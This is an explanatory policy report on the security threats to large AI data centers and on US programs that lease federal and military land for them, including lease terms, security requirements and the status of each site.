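# Siting AI Data Centers on Federal and Military Land and Protecting Them Against Attack

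## What an AI data center consists of and what attackers want from it

An AI data center campus is a site with one or more buildings of AI chips and the power, cooling and network equipment that serves them. Companies use these campuses to train AI models and run them for customers. Since 2025 the US government has offered private builders land for campuses at Energy Department sites, on military bases and on other public property, citing speed, electric power and available land. Separately, analysts and some officials have argued that the largest campuses are becoming strategic assets, and have proposed defending them with air defenses, underground construction and military guards.

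For now, owners are mostly responsible for protecting their data centers. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the industry is not designated as critical infrastructure under NSM-22, the presidential memorandum that assigns federal agencies to vital sectors. No agency is therefore responsible for studying new threats to data centers or leading the national response to an attack on one.

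### From the substation to the chip

High-voltage lines carry electricity to a campus's substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use. Many campuses also have on-site power plants that serve them directly. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas turbines and add a grid connection as it grew, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI.

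If the main supply fails, batteries known as uninterruptible power supplies carry the load while diesel generators start. Plans for one campus in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 such generators. Diesel is only a temporary source, because at gigawatt scale, running the generators for a few hours can trigger the heavier permit requirements of US air-pollution law.

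Inside the building, distribution units split the current among racks, the metal cabinets that hold the computers. Nvidia's standard AI rack stands a little over two meters tall, takes up about half a square meter of floor and holds 72 AI chips. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with around 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and air cannot carry it away fast enough. Coolant therefore runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the computer hall. Outside, a chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator, moves the heat into the air by blowing air across its coils or evaporating water in a cooling tower.

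Data enters and leaves over fiber-optic lines that end in network rooms, which *Data Centers* (Livio, Gattie and colleagues, 2025) lists alongside the power and cooling plant as standard parts of a large facility. Distance from users matters little. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. A remote desert site is therefore suitable if it has fiber. If someone cuts the fiber, the campus stops serving users even if all the chips are undamaged.

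### How big the campuses are, and what stands outdoors

The largest operating campus is Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to the November estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 megawatts and Abilene with 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The campus figures leave out cooling and other overhead, which typically raise peak demand by 20 to 40 percent. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

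Campuses vary more in land area. Epoch AI measured the first Colossus site, in Memphis, at under 100 acres (0.39 square kilometers), Abilene at 875 acres, and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at about 2,700 acres (11 square kilometers). Developers have announced far larger ones. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College cite a 13,000-acre project in Montana and a proposed 40,000-acre campus in Utah with its own nine-gigawatt power station. Those plans deserve some caution, because Epoch AI counts a future site only once construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely, and no site on its list comes near nine gigawatts.

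At Abilene, the computer buildings cover only about a tenth of the land. They house the chips, and the batteries and network rooms are normally indoors too. The substation and its transformers, the backup generators, the chillers and any power plant are generally outdoors, in the yard or on the roof. The chillers have to be outdoors because they release heat to the atmosphere. All this exposed equipment makes a campus nearly impossible to hide. Analysts at Epoch AI identified an Amazon data center in Madison County from features such as its cooling units and generators, which were visible in aerial and satellite images.

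Some of the slowest equipment to replace on a campus is outdoors, although the most expensive is indoors. Delivery times for transformers have grown from under a year to more than four years, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (November 2025), and only two US plants can make the large units. The delivery times are medians from 2023 and 2024 and vary by project. Even so, a badly timed transformer order could take longer than building the Abilene campus, which Epoch AI puts at around two years. Gas turbines are also hard to get. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) found that they were sold out across the market, although they think special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for key parts.

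### Three harms and four kinds of attacker

The most obvious harm is loss of service or hardware, which can shut a campus down for an hour or a year. An attacker can cause this without damaging any chips. In light of the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that knocking out cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline.

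Attackers can steal model weights while the campus keeps running. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model. Producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labor, but a thief can easily use them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study with input from 21 experts, weighs this danger against one advantage for the defender, which is the size of the files. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and moving them out over a network unnoticed is hard.

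Tampering means altering the model, its training data or the machines so that the system serves the attacker while its owner still trusts it. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists poisoning training runs and exploiting firmware (the built-in software of chips and circuit boards) as separate dangers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) contrasts tampering with an outage, because the systems may appear to perform well while malicious code spreads through the infrastructure beneath them.

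Public evidence of attacks on AI campuses is limited, so the entries below are judgments about what each kind of attacker would most plausibly want and do.

| Attacker | Loss of service or hardware | Theft of model weights | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| States at war | Main aim: missiles, drones and cyberattacks on power, cooling and buildings | Secondary once strikes begin | Possible if prepared in peacetime |
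| States acting covertly | Deniable sabotage, by agents or through supplied parts | Main aim | Doctored hardware, poisoned training data |
| Extremists or criminals | Main aim: vandalism, arson, extortion | For ransom or resale | Unlikely; needs skill and long access |
| Insiders | Switching off or breaking equipment | Copying files they have permission to open | Altering code or data |

An insider here is a person with authorized access who steals, sabotages or helps an attacker, so the last row often overlaps with the others. State and nonstate attackers can also be hard to tell apart. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or back nonstate groups, which can then use methods that most analysts would expect only from a government. As for extremists, the Department of Homeland Security has flagged anti-technology activists as an emerging threat, according to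 WIRED reporting relayed in AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*.

These distinctions matter for spending because protection against one harm often does nothing against another. The isolated facility in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* uses data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction, as part of a design to stop anyone from extracting or altering the weights. A drone that hits the chillers outside would still shut the facility down. An air-defense battery would not stop an employee with a valid password, and neither the battery nor the diodes would detect a control device hidden in a transformer before it left the factory.

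Protecting against one harm can make another worse. Keeping a second copy of the weights at a distant site lets a company survive the loss of a campus, but it also gives thieves a second target. Splitting a training run across several sites creates a similar risk because data must travel between them, and former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even privately held fiber is highly vulnerable to state attackers. Harris and Harris also note that an adversary could make theft easier by destroying a secure facility, since its owner may have to move the work to a less secure one.

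### Active defense and passive protection

Hardening is any measure that makes a site harder to damage, enter or steal from. Hardening against drones and missiles takes two forms. Active defense detects an incoming weapon and stops it before it hits, for instance by jamming it or by destroying it with another missile or drone, called an interceptor. Passive protection uses walls, burial, spacing and spare parts to reduce the damage from a hit.

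Active defense and passive protection fail in different ways. Active defense has to stop each weapon separately, so an attacker can try saturation, which means sending more weapons at once than the defense can engage. Passive protection needs no warning or crew, but it protects only what the builder has covered, so a thick roof over the chips does not protect the cooling plant. A spare transformer in a warehouse also counts as passive protection. It does not stop an attack, but it may shorten an outage more than a wall would, because a new transformer takes so long to arrive.

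Brookings lists defenses ranging from reinforced and underground buildings to jamming and air defense, but warns that they are expensive and may not withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones or the loss of outside power. The warning is about sites in unstable regions abroad. These defenses would have the same physical limits in Texas, though the chance of such an attack would differ.

### Who proposed defending AI clusters, and against what

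In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and influential call to guard AI clusters like military sites. He argued that AI systems much smarter than humans could arrive within the decade and would decide military competition between states (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He urged companies to build their clusters in the United States rather than in dictatorships offering money.

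His main fear was Chinese theft. The security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, calls for protecting the model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, which are the technical discoveries behind the models. It recommends data centers with no outside network connection and with "physical security on par with most secure military bases", including cleared staff, fortifications and an on-site response team. These measures are meant to stop people from getting in and data from getting out. They do less to protect the algorithmic secrets, which researchers remember and discuss in offices far from any data center campus. To protect those, he wanted vetting and secure workplaces.

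The series discusses physical attack much less. A later chapter, *IV. The Project*, says in one sentence that data centers should be protected against "adversary sabotage, or outright attack", but doesn't explain how. According to a footnote elsewhere in the series, a country that is falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's clusters before the gap became permanent.

Gladstone AI's report of April 2025 gave sabotage new prominence. Harris and Harris, who wrote it, had toured a working data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. One operator estimated that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris conclude that $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than half a year. This estimate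 rests on expert judgment at one site, and outsiders cannot check it because the method was redacted on request. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that they learned of an attack on a similar data center that would have shut it down for months had it succeeded.

One operator told them that simple, inexpensive additions to the building would stop the cheapest versions of the attack. They also want people with experience of sabotage to test designs before construction, and they want the United States to make more of the parts itself, because many transformers contain Chinese components that could serve as back doors. They criticize existing work on securing model weights, including RAND's widely used security levels, for covering theft but not drones, missiles or physical sabotage. Their goal is to make an attack hard enough that the United States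 could tell who did it and credibly threaten to retaliate, though they do not expect to make data centers impenetrable.

Later that year, the Foreign Policy Research Institute published an article that proposes designating certain clusters as "National Compute Nodes". These would get priority access to transformers and power, and physical defenses comparable to those of strategic ports and air bases. But most of the article is about supply problems caused by mineral embargoes and slow factories, which air defenses would not address.

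In a Modern War Institute article written after the Gulf strikes, Vogt and Kollars consider the threat to data centers in open war. They describe data centers as large, fixed and expensive targets that depend on local power, water and data lines, and whose loss affects every organization that relies on them. They plan for sabotage, cyberattack and conventional military strikes, but not for theft of models. They expect national borders to give campuses inside the United States some protection against all but the most aggressive attacks, and they see a need for defense planning if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen very large sites.

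## Data centers on Energy Department and other civilian federal land

The program to put AI data centers on federal land began in January 2025 with detailed security conditions for any company that leased a site. Six months later, a new president kept the offer of land but dropped those conditions. The Energy Department has since invited proposals at several of its sites and picked developers for two, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. As of late August 2026, neither developer appeared to have signed a lease.

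### Biden's order and Trump's order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. Biden (2025), in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, said that private companies would build on the leased sites "at speed and scale", and that this would also hasten the move to clean energy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), gave the Defense and Energy Departments until the end of February to find at least three sites each, until the end of March to invite bids and until the end of June to name winners. It set tenants a target of starting construction by January 1, 2026 and reaching full capacity by the end of 2027.

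The tenant would own the data center and pay for everything, including rent at market value and enough new clean power to match the campus's consumption hour by hour. The leases also had to contain security terms, so far as the two departments judged them lawful and in the public interest. The tenant would follow technical standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights, which Biden's order specifically named. It would disclose who had funded the campus or the models running there, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds. It would also work with a federal institute to assess the risks of its models, and offer the government access to them for national security work at market rates or better.

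No tenant ever agreed to these terms, because President Trump revoked the order before the Energy Department invited its first applications. By then the department had only named 16 possible sites and asked companies for ideas, in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, published on April 3, 2025. It said the sites were attractive because they already had energy infrastructure and might get fast permits for new power plants such as nuclear reactors. It kept the end of 2027 as the target for starting operations. In its formal request, the department said the government expected to offer either a long-term ground lease or an easement, which is a right to use land for a stated purpose.

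Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on July 23, 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A project gets the order's benefits if it passes any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand;
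- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Every data center project meets the power demand test by definition, so the other tests matter mainly for the power lines, turbine plants and chip factories the order also covers.

Most of Trump's order is about environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before they make it. The order directs agencies to look for categorical exclusions, which are classes of action that normally do no significant harm and can skip the full study. It presumes that federal loans and grants covering less than half of a project's cost do not trigger a review. It also directs agencies to consult once about the effects on endangered species of common construction work over the next ten years, and the Environmental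 Protection Agency to find polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse.

The next day the Energy Department cut its list of 16 sites to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant and the Savannah River Site. All four have been used for nuclear research, uranium enrichment or weapons production. The department invited applications for Idaho on September 8, 2025 and for Oak Ridge and Savannah River on September 30, with Paducah to follow.

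### What the tenant gets and what the government keeps

After a solicitation closes, the Energy Department picks one or more companies to negotiate with, though it may not lease to any of them. It can sign a lease before the environmental review is finished, but the lease must be conditional on the review ending in a decision to go ahead. Until then, the company can usually do little more than design the project and apply for permits. The department's solicitation for Oak Ridge, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), lets bidders on one parcel pay for the environmental study or write it themselves. For the other parcel, the department may be able to rely on a study from 2011.

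The power to lease comes from older laws. The Oak Ridge solicitation cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and Trump's order also cites a section of the law that created the Energy Department. Neither president's order expanded these powers.

Tenants receive mostly bare land. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a law firm's account of a briefing for bidders, the department would give Idaho tenants no access to its internal power network, no water rights and no fiber connection. Developers would have to buy water rights on the open market. Oak Ridge is better located, with a strong regional grid and fiber nearby, but tenants still have to arrange and pay for their own connections. This weakens the department's early argument about energy infrastructure already in place, because a developer on private land next to the same lines would face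 much the same negotiation with the utility.

The government remains the landowner and, under the Oak Ridge solicitation, keeps a good deal of control. Officials can enter at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency. The tenant needs written approval to sublet, to transfer the lease or to pledge it to a lender. When the lease ends, the tenant must clear the site and restore the land, unless the government decides to keep the buildings, which it can do without paying for them. The lease will set the conditions under which the government can end it early.

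The department has not reserved a fixed share of the computing for itself. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), written for the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that rent at Idaho is to be mainly cash, though applicants may offer payment in kind or propose to supply computing. At Oak Ridge, the department hopes a campus can help meet the national laboratory's computing needs from October 2028, but the solicitation does not require the department to buy anything.

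Officials describe the projects as privately funded, and the solicitations offer no grants. However, in the Oak Ridge document, the department invites bidders to seek federal financing from its Loan Programs Office, which has no maximum loan size.

### Where the four sites stand

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Power source | Money | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah | NextEra Energy, Brookfield and three local utilities | About 1,200 MW of computing; up to 1,800 MW of utility capacity | 2,000 MW of gas, 2,600 MW of batteries | $100 billion, private | Partnership announced July 29, 2026; completion in 2032 |
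| Savannah River | Amentum | 1,000 MW data center | About 2,000 MW on site, gas first and nuclear later | No figure announced | Chosen July 20, 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge | None | 245 acres offered; no megawatts set | Left to bidders; interest in nuclear and geothermal | Tenant pays | Department turning down proposals, August 2026 |
| Idaho | None publicly named | At least 44,000 acres offered; no megawatts set | Left to bidders; nuclear favored | Tenant pays | Selection due December 19, 2025 |

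The largest plan is for a campus at Paducah, Kentucky. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reports that the power company NextEra, the investment firm Brookfield and their partners signed the agreement with the department. If they build it in full, the campus will have more computing power than any operating today. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news excerpt relayed by the Society of Environmental Journalists, says the gas plants would connect to the local grid. The agreement is probably not yet a lease, since a department spokesman was still talking in late August about completing and signing one.

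Savannah River belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency chose Amentum, an engineering and government-services contractor, from the companies that had answered its solicitation by December 2025. *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026), the agency's announcement, states that selection is not a final lease award. The project still needs permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals. The nuclear part of the power supply is the least certain, because the announcement names neither a reactor nor a date.

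The department received proposals for Oak Ridge but decided not to pursue them for now. Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026) reports that the department is concentrating on Paducah and on Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in Ohio. Portsmouth was on the April 2025 list of 16 sites but not among the four chosen that July, so the department has departed from its shortlist.

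The Idaho site has by far the most available land, but there has been the least news about it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* lists about 44,000 acres as available, while Hogan Lovells reports that officials offered bidders about 100,000. The department does not appear to have named a developer there since its December 2025 selection date passed.

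So far, building on federal land has not proved faster than building on private land. The Idaho solicitation allows 6 to 18 months for development and one to two years for construction. If Amentum had signed a lease on the day it was selected and kept to that timetable, its data center would open between January 2028 and January 2030. Even the earlier date misses the department's original target of operating by the end of 2027. On private land at Abilene, Texas, construction takes around two years. The first selection at the federal sites came 15 months after the April 2025 request, and no tenant could break ground before then. However, the first projects in any program are slow, and part of Paducah may open well before 2032.

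### Interior Department land

The Interior Department manages far more land than the Energy Department, mostly in the West, but its part in the program is less developed. Under Biden's order, its Bureau of Land Management would have supplied sites for clean power plants to serve data centers on nearby Defense or Energy Department land. The bureau was to favor sites near high-voltage lines with at least a gigawatt of spare capacity and, if possible, to designate at least five zones for geothermal power.

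Trump's order drops this division. It tells both the Interior and Energy Departments to offer authorizations on sites their secretaries identify. The departments must first consult industry and, on the choice of companies, the Commerce Department. For Interior land, the legal basis is the Federal Land Policy and Management Act, the general law on land run by the Bureau of Land Management. The order sets no number of sites and no deadline. It requires a competition for leases on military bases but does not require Interior to hold one.

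### Local opposition and the official replies

The news excerpt that SEJ relayed adds overcoming growing local opposition to data centers to the official reasons of speed, power and land. The Energy Department has not given this reason, but federal ownership does have that effect in some places. The Oak Ridge solicitation states that federal property inside the city is not subject to local zoning, although the department will coordinate with local governments. This applies to the 95-acre parcel beside the national laboratory. On the other parcel, which is surrounded by private land, the department expects tenants to follow local rules for industrial use.

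Hellbender Press reports that Anderson and Roane counties, which share the Oak Ridge area, are imposing two-year moratoriums on data centers. The moratoriums do not bind the city of Oak Ridge, where both parcels are. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group in Knoxville, wants an 18-month national moratorium while governments write rules on pollution, cost and risk. It argues that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power company, is returning to fossil fuels at its customers' expense because of forecasts of electricity demand that are too speculative.

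Officials respond to concerns about cost by saying that the new campuses will supply their own power. The National Nuclear Security Administration says that on-site generation at Savannah River will meet the project's needs without shifting costs to other customers, in line with the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Tamborrino describes that pledge as nonbinding. This response also doesn't address the complaint about fossil fuels, since both selected projects would start on natural gas. Biden's order would have required clean power.

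Development of the Oak Ridge land is also disputed because of the site's history. The larger parcel includes the 44-acre footprint of K-25, a demolished plant that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs and is now part of a national historical park. A platform for viewing the footprint opened five weeks before the department offered the land to developers. Under the solicitation, building on the footprint requires the consent of the parties to a 2012 preservation agreement. The solicitation also presumes that any new building would have to show visitors the scale of the old one, which was a mile from end to end.

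None of this proves that opposition stopped the Oak Ridge projects. The only explanation Ben Williams, an Energy Department spokesman, gave Hellbender Press was that the department was putting its resources elsewhere. He said it had not yet decided whether large data centers would be part of the site's future, and that land, water and transmission lines made Oak Ridge suitable for them.

The U.S. Department of Energy promises in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* to consult federally recognized tribes, states and local governments. The Oak Ridge solicitation also lists good relations with tribes among its objectives.

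### What the solicitations require on security

Officials often cite national security in support of the program, but they mean that more computing and electricity at home would make the country stronger, not that the campuses would be harder to attack or rob. In the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement of the four sites, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said they would strengthen national security, improve grid reliability and lower energy costs. The administration's AI Action Plan calls for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work, but as a separate project.

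The land offered in the Oak Ridge solicitation comes with little protection. The solicitation says of both parcels: "There are no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions to the Property." The parcel by the laboratory is outside the laboratory's fence, and a state highway runs through it. Some land to the west of that parcel is a controlled area with patrol roads, but the controlled area doesn't include the tenant's land. The K-25 parcel shares its roads with neighbors and is next to a museum that receives visitors every day.

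If the government thinks a fence or boundary marker is necessary, the tenant must put one up at its own expense, and the government must approve the type. Development and construction on the property will be "subject to DOE security requirements", which the solicitation does not set out. The solicitation also bans "structures, activities, and operations that adversely affect site security". This rule protects the Energy Department's site from the tenant's activities and does not address attacks on the tenant. The lease includes no government services unless the tenant negotiates for them, so a company could not assume that the department's guard forces would cover its campus.

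Screening for foreign influence is much more thorough. A bidder must be a US company with majority domestic ownership and control. It must disclose the foreign connections of every participant in the project and report changes within 15 business days throughout the lease. The department reviews these risks before selecting a bidder and monitors them afterward. It can demand the removal of a person or company, and it can end the lease if it finds a serious risk that the tenant cannot reduce. The tenant cannot appeal. These powers could help against a hostile investor or a contractor with hidden ties to a foreign state, but they would do less about an employee who starts stealing after passing every check.

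The general lease requirements at Oak Ridge keep a version of the investor screening in Biden's order but leave out its other security requirements. They name no cybersecurity standard and do not mention model weights. Biden's order also made security measures one of the criteria for choosing a winner. The department judges Oak Ridge proposals on the project, the plan for carrying it out, the return to the government, the bidder's experience and the bidder's finances, with no separate heading for security.

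The leases may turn out stricter. The solicitation lets the government impose any further requirement it considers necessary, and the Savannah River project has yet to undergo a security evaluation. A weapons site may well get tougher terms than a parcel beside a museum. But the government would negotiate those terms with each developer. Trump's order makes leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations" but sets no security conditions for leases on Energy or Interior Department land.

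## Data centers on military bases

Since October 2025, the Air Force and the Army have offered private developers land on 19 bases for AI data centers. The Army has picked developers for two of them, Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, but neither base appeared to have a signed lease as of late November 2026.

A data center on a military base may get little protection from the base's fences, gates and armed guards, so it may not be much safer than one on the Energy Department's open parcels at Oak Ridge. The Air Force would rather give each campus its own entrance outside the base fence, and the Army expects tenants to provide their own fencing and police.

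### How an enhanced use lease works

An enhanced use lease is a long lease of military land to a private developer in return for cash or services. 10 U.S.C. 2667 lets the military services lease "non-excess" land, meaning land they want to keep but are not fully using. The service still owns the land, while the company designs, pays for and builds the data center, then owns and runs it. Under the Army's January 2026 notice to bidders, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), a project must be viable without any Army contribution, and the tenant must restore the land before the lease ends.

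The rent must be at least the fair market value, which the Army sets by appraisal. A tenant can pay in cash or in kind, for instance by building something the base needs or supplying electricity or computing. The Army prefers payment in kind and the Air Force prefers cash, according to CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission*. Analysts told CoStar that payment in kind makes a project's finances harder to value. They also warned that rent resets, which raise the rent to market value during a long lease, have squeezed investors in the past.

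The Air Force does not rule out payment in kind. *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, a set of official answers posted by Edwards Air Force Base in California, suggests that tenants' payments could support gyms and chapels on the base. If a tenant builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force also wants first refusal on the electricity during a grid outage.

The stated aims are mostly financial and industrial. The Army wrote in its notice that its objective is to maximize the financial return on the land. The Air Force told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it wanted to speed up construction and get value from its property (*Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has called AI a strategic asset, but he was talking about the Army's need for computing, not about protecting commercial campuses from attack.

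### The offers and deals so far

| Offer | Land | Lease | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | About 3,100 acres on five bases | Up to 50 years | Campuses of at least 100 MW, in phases if necessary | Selections planned for January 2026 |
| Army, January 2026: Fort Bliss | 1,384 acres | 50 years | Plan for at least 100 MW generated on site | Carlyle in talks; first operations due by September 2027 |
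| Army, January 2026: Dugway | About 1,201 acres | 50 years | Plan for at least 100 MW generated on site | CyrusOne in talks; first operations due in fiscal 2029 |
| Air Force, April 2026 | About 4,700 acres on three Alaska bases | Long-term | Bids may not count on selling power to the government | Proposals were due June 29, 2026 |
| Army, November 2026 | Parcels on nine bases | 25 years, extendable | Power plant compulsory, data center optional | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

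The first five bases where the Air Force offered land for data centers were Edwards in California, Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey and Robins in Georgia. About two-thirds of the land is at Edwards, where the Air Force tests the B-21 bomber, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*. Tenants must arrange and pay for all their own utilities.

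The Air Force planned to approve its choices by January 12, 2026, but the projects seem to have moved slowly. According to 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), a later Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, most projects beyond the Army's first two were still out to bid or under evaluation, with no formal contracts.

The Air Force is offering land for data centers in Alaska at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station (U.S. Air Force, *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*). Bidders' plans may not include government purchases of computing or power, according to the solicitation quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Air Force Eyes Arctic AI Boom With New Data Center Push* (2026). By September 2026, the Pentagon wanted as many as a dozen data centers near Anchorage, Healy and Fairbanks, according to Herbert's *Forget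 jets and helicopters* (2026). The Air Force does not appear to have chosen a developer for Clear.

The Army's two deals are further along but still conditional. It offered four bases in January 2026, and in March it picked the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss and the data center operator CyrusOne for Dugway. Selection gives each company an exclusive period to negotiate a lease, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Army expects initial operations at Fort Bliss in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, and at Dugway in fiscal 2029.

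At Abilene's pace of construction, Carlyle could probably open only a first part of the Fort Bliss campus by the planned date, even if it signed a lease right away. The Army has not announced the power capacity of either campus. The solicitation required bidders to plan for at least 100 megawatts of on-site generation and to meet the full campus's needs within five years of signing, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships.

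Li reports an investment of about $2 billion in each project, while Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) gives only "billions". Li's figure is about a fiftieth of the announced spending at Paducah. If it is right, either these campuses are much smaller than Paducah or the figure excludes the cost of most of the chips.

The Army prioritized power plants in its later rounds. In June 2026, it invited companies to build power plants, without data centers, on seven other bases. J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) reports that in the November round, a company may propose a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army will reject a data center alone. The plant must be able to supply the host base for at least 14 days if the grid fails.

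Two of the nine bases, Fort Hood in Texas and Fort Bragg in North Carolina, were also in the January round, in which the Army selected no one for either. The other seven are:

- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Sierra Army Depot, California
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah

According to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026), the new leases would run for 25 years rather than 50, with a possible extension.

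Building on a base may not be faster than building on private land. The Defense Department first has to weigh the military's own needs, environmental effects and the interests of local communities and tribes. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), warns that these requirements could make building on federal land too slow for such a fast-growing industry. The Air Force also intends to finish its environmental reviews before it signs a lease, whereas the Energy Department can sign a conditional lease first.

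### Where the parcels lie and who may enter

The Air Force describes the parcels at Edwards as lying "around the inside perimeter" of the base, so a tenant's workers might have to pass through a military gate every day. To avoid this, the Air Force says it will make every effort to "move the fence" so that the campus has an entrance separate from base security. If a parcel's location means this is not feasible, construction workers and data center staff will have to meet the base's security requirements. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, posted at Arnold, gives the same answers for all five bases in the first round.

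Once the Air Force has moved the base fence so that the campus is outside it, people can reach the campus entrance without passing a military checkpoint, even though the campus is still on federal land. The tenant then needs its own barriers and entry checks, much as it would on private land. A campus that stays inside the fence has an extra barrier against intruders, but construction would be more complicated because every contractor and delivery would have to satisfy the base's rules.

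The location of the Army's parcels is less clear. Neither its January notice nor its March announcement gives the position of the Fort Bliss and Dugway land relative to the fence. For the other two bases in that round, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) describes contracting documents that place the Fort Hood land within half a mile of homes and businesses, and several possible Fort Bragg sites within half a mile of civilian housing. These distances suggest that the parcels are near the edges of the bases.

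### Who guards the campus

The Air Force uses military protection as a selling point, telling developers on its Edwards page that the parcels "enjoy the security and tax benefits of military-patrolled federal property". Patrols could deter trespassers and might notice an intruder sooner than a private guard force working alone. But the page does not promise guards for the data center itself or explain whether patrols would continue around a parcel after the Air Force moved the fence.

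The Army puts more of the work on the tenant. According to Strategic Partnerships' summary of the January solicitation, developers must provide perimeter fencing, police and fire protection, roads, and utilities. Bidders also had to submit a plan for cyber, physical, and supply-chain security. The Army's notice for the June power plants, reposted by FedOps, includes "securing" the plant in the tenant's duties. An Army tenant should therefore not expect soldiers to guard its site unless its lease provides for them.

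The military may still be more helpful than an ordinary landlord. Its police and emergency crews could be close by, and a commander has an interest in what happens next to the base. But this does not give a tenant a right to air defense, and even the power to disable a drone over the campus depends on separate laws. An enemy planning to strike the base might also hit the campus.

The November round could produce buildings that are much better protected. The Army's first choice is hardened, physically isolated campuses that can process Top Secret data and meet ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for places where people handle highly sensitive intelligence. Its second choice is very large commercial-style data centers for AI and other heavy computing, for which J News Network mentions an energy-efficiency target but no comparable security standard. Even the hardened campuses might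 not withstand a missile, because ICD 705 is mainly meant to keep people out and prevent eavesdropping.

### Whether commercial and military work share buildings

The Air Force does not expect soldiers' data and commercial models to normally run in the same building, an arrangement that would give the military a direct reason to protect the building. It says its data centers will primarily serve commercial customers, and it neither requires nor guarantees any Air Force use. An owner could sell computing to an Air Force unit, but only under a separate agreement outside the lease. The Alaska solicitation, reposted by SamSearch, likewise offers land on active bases for "private commercial data center use."

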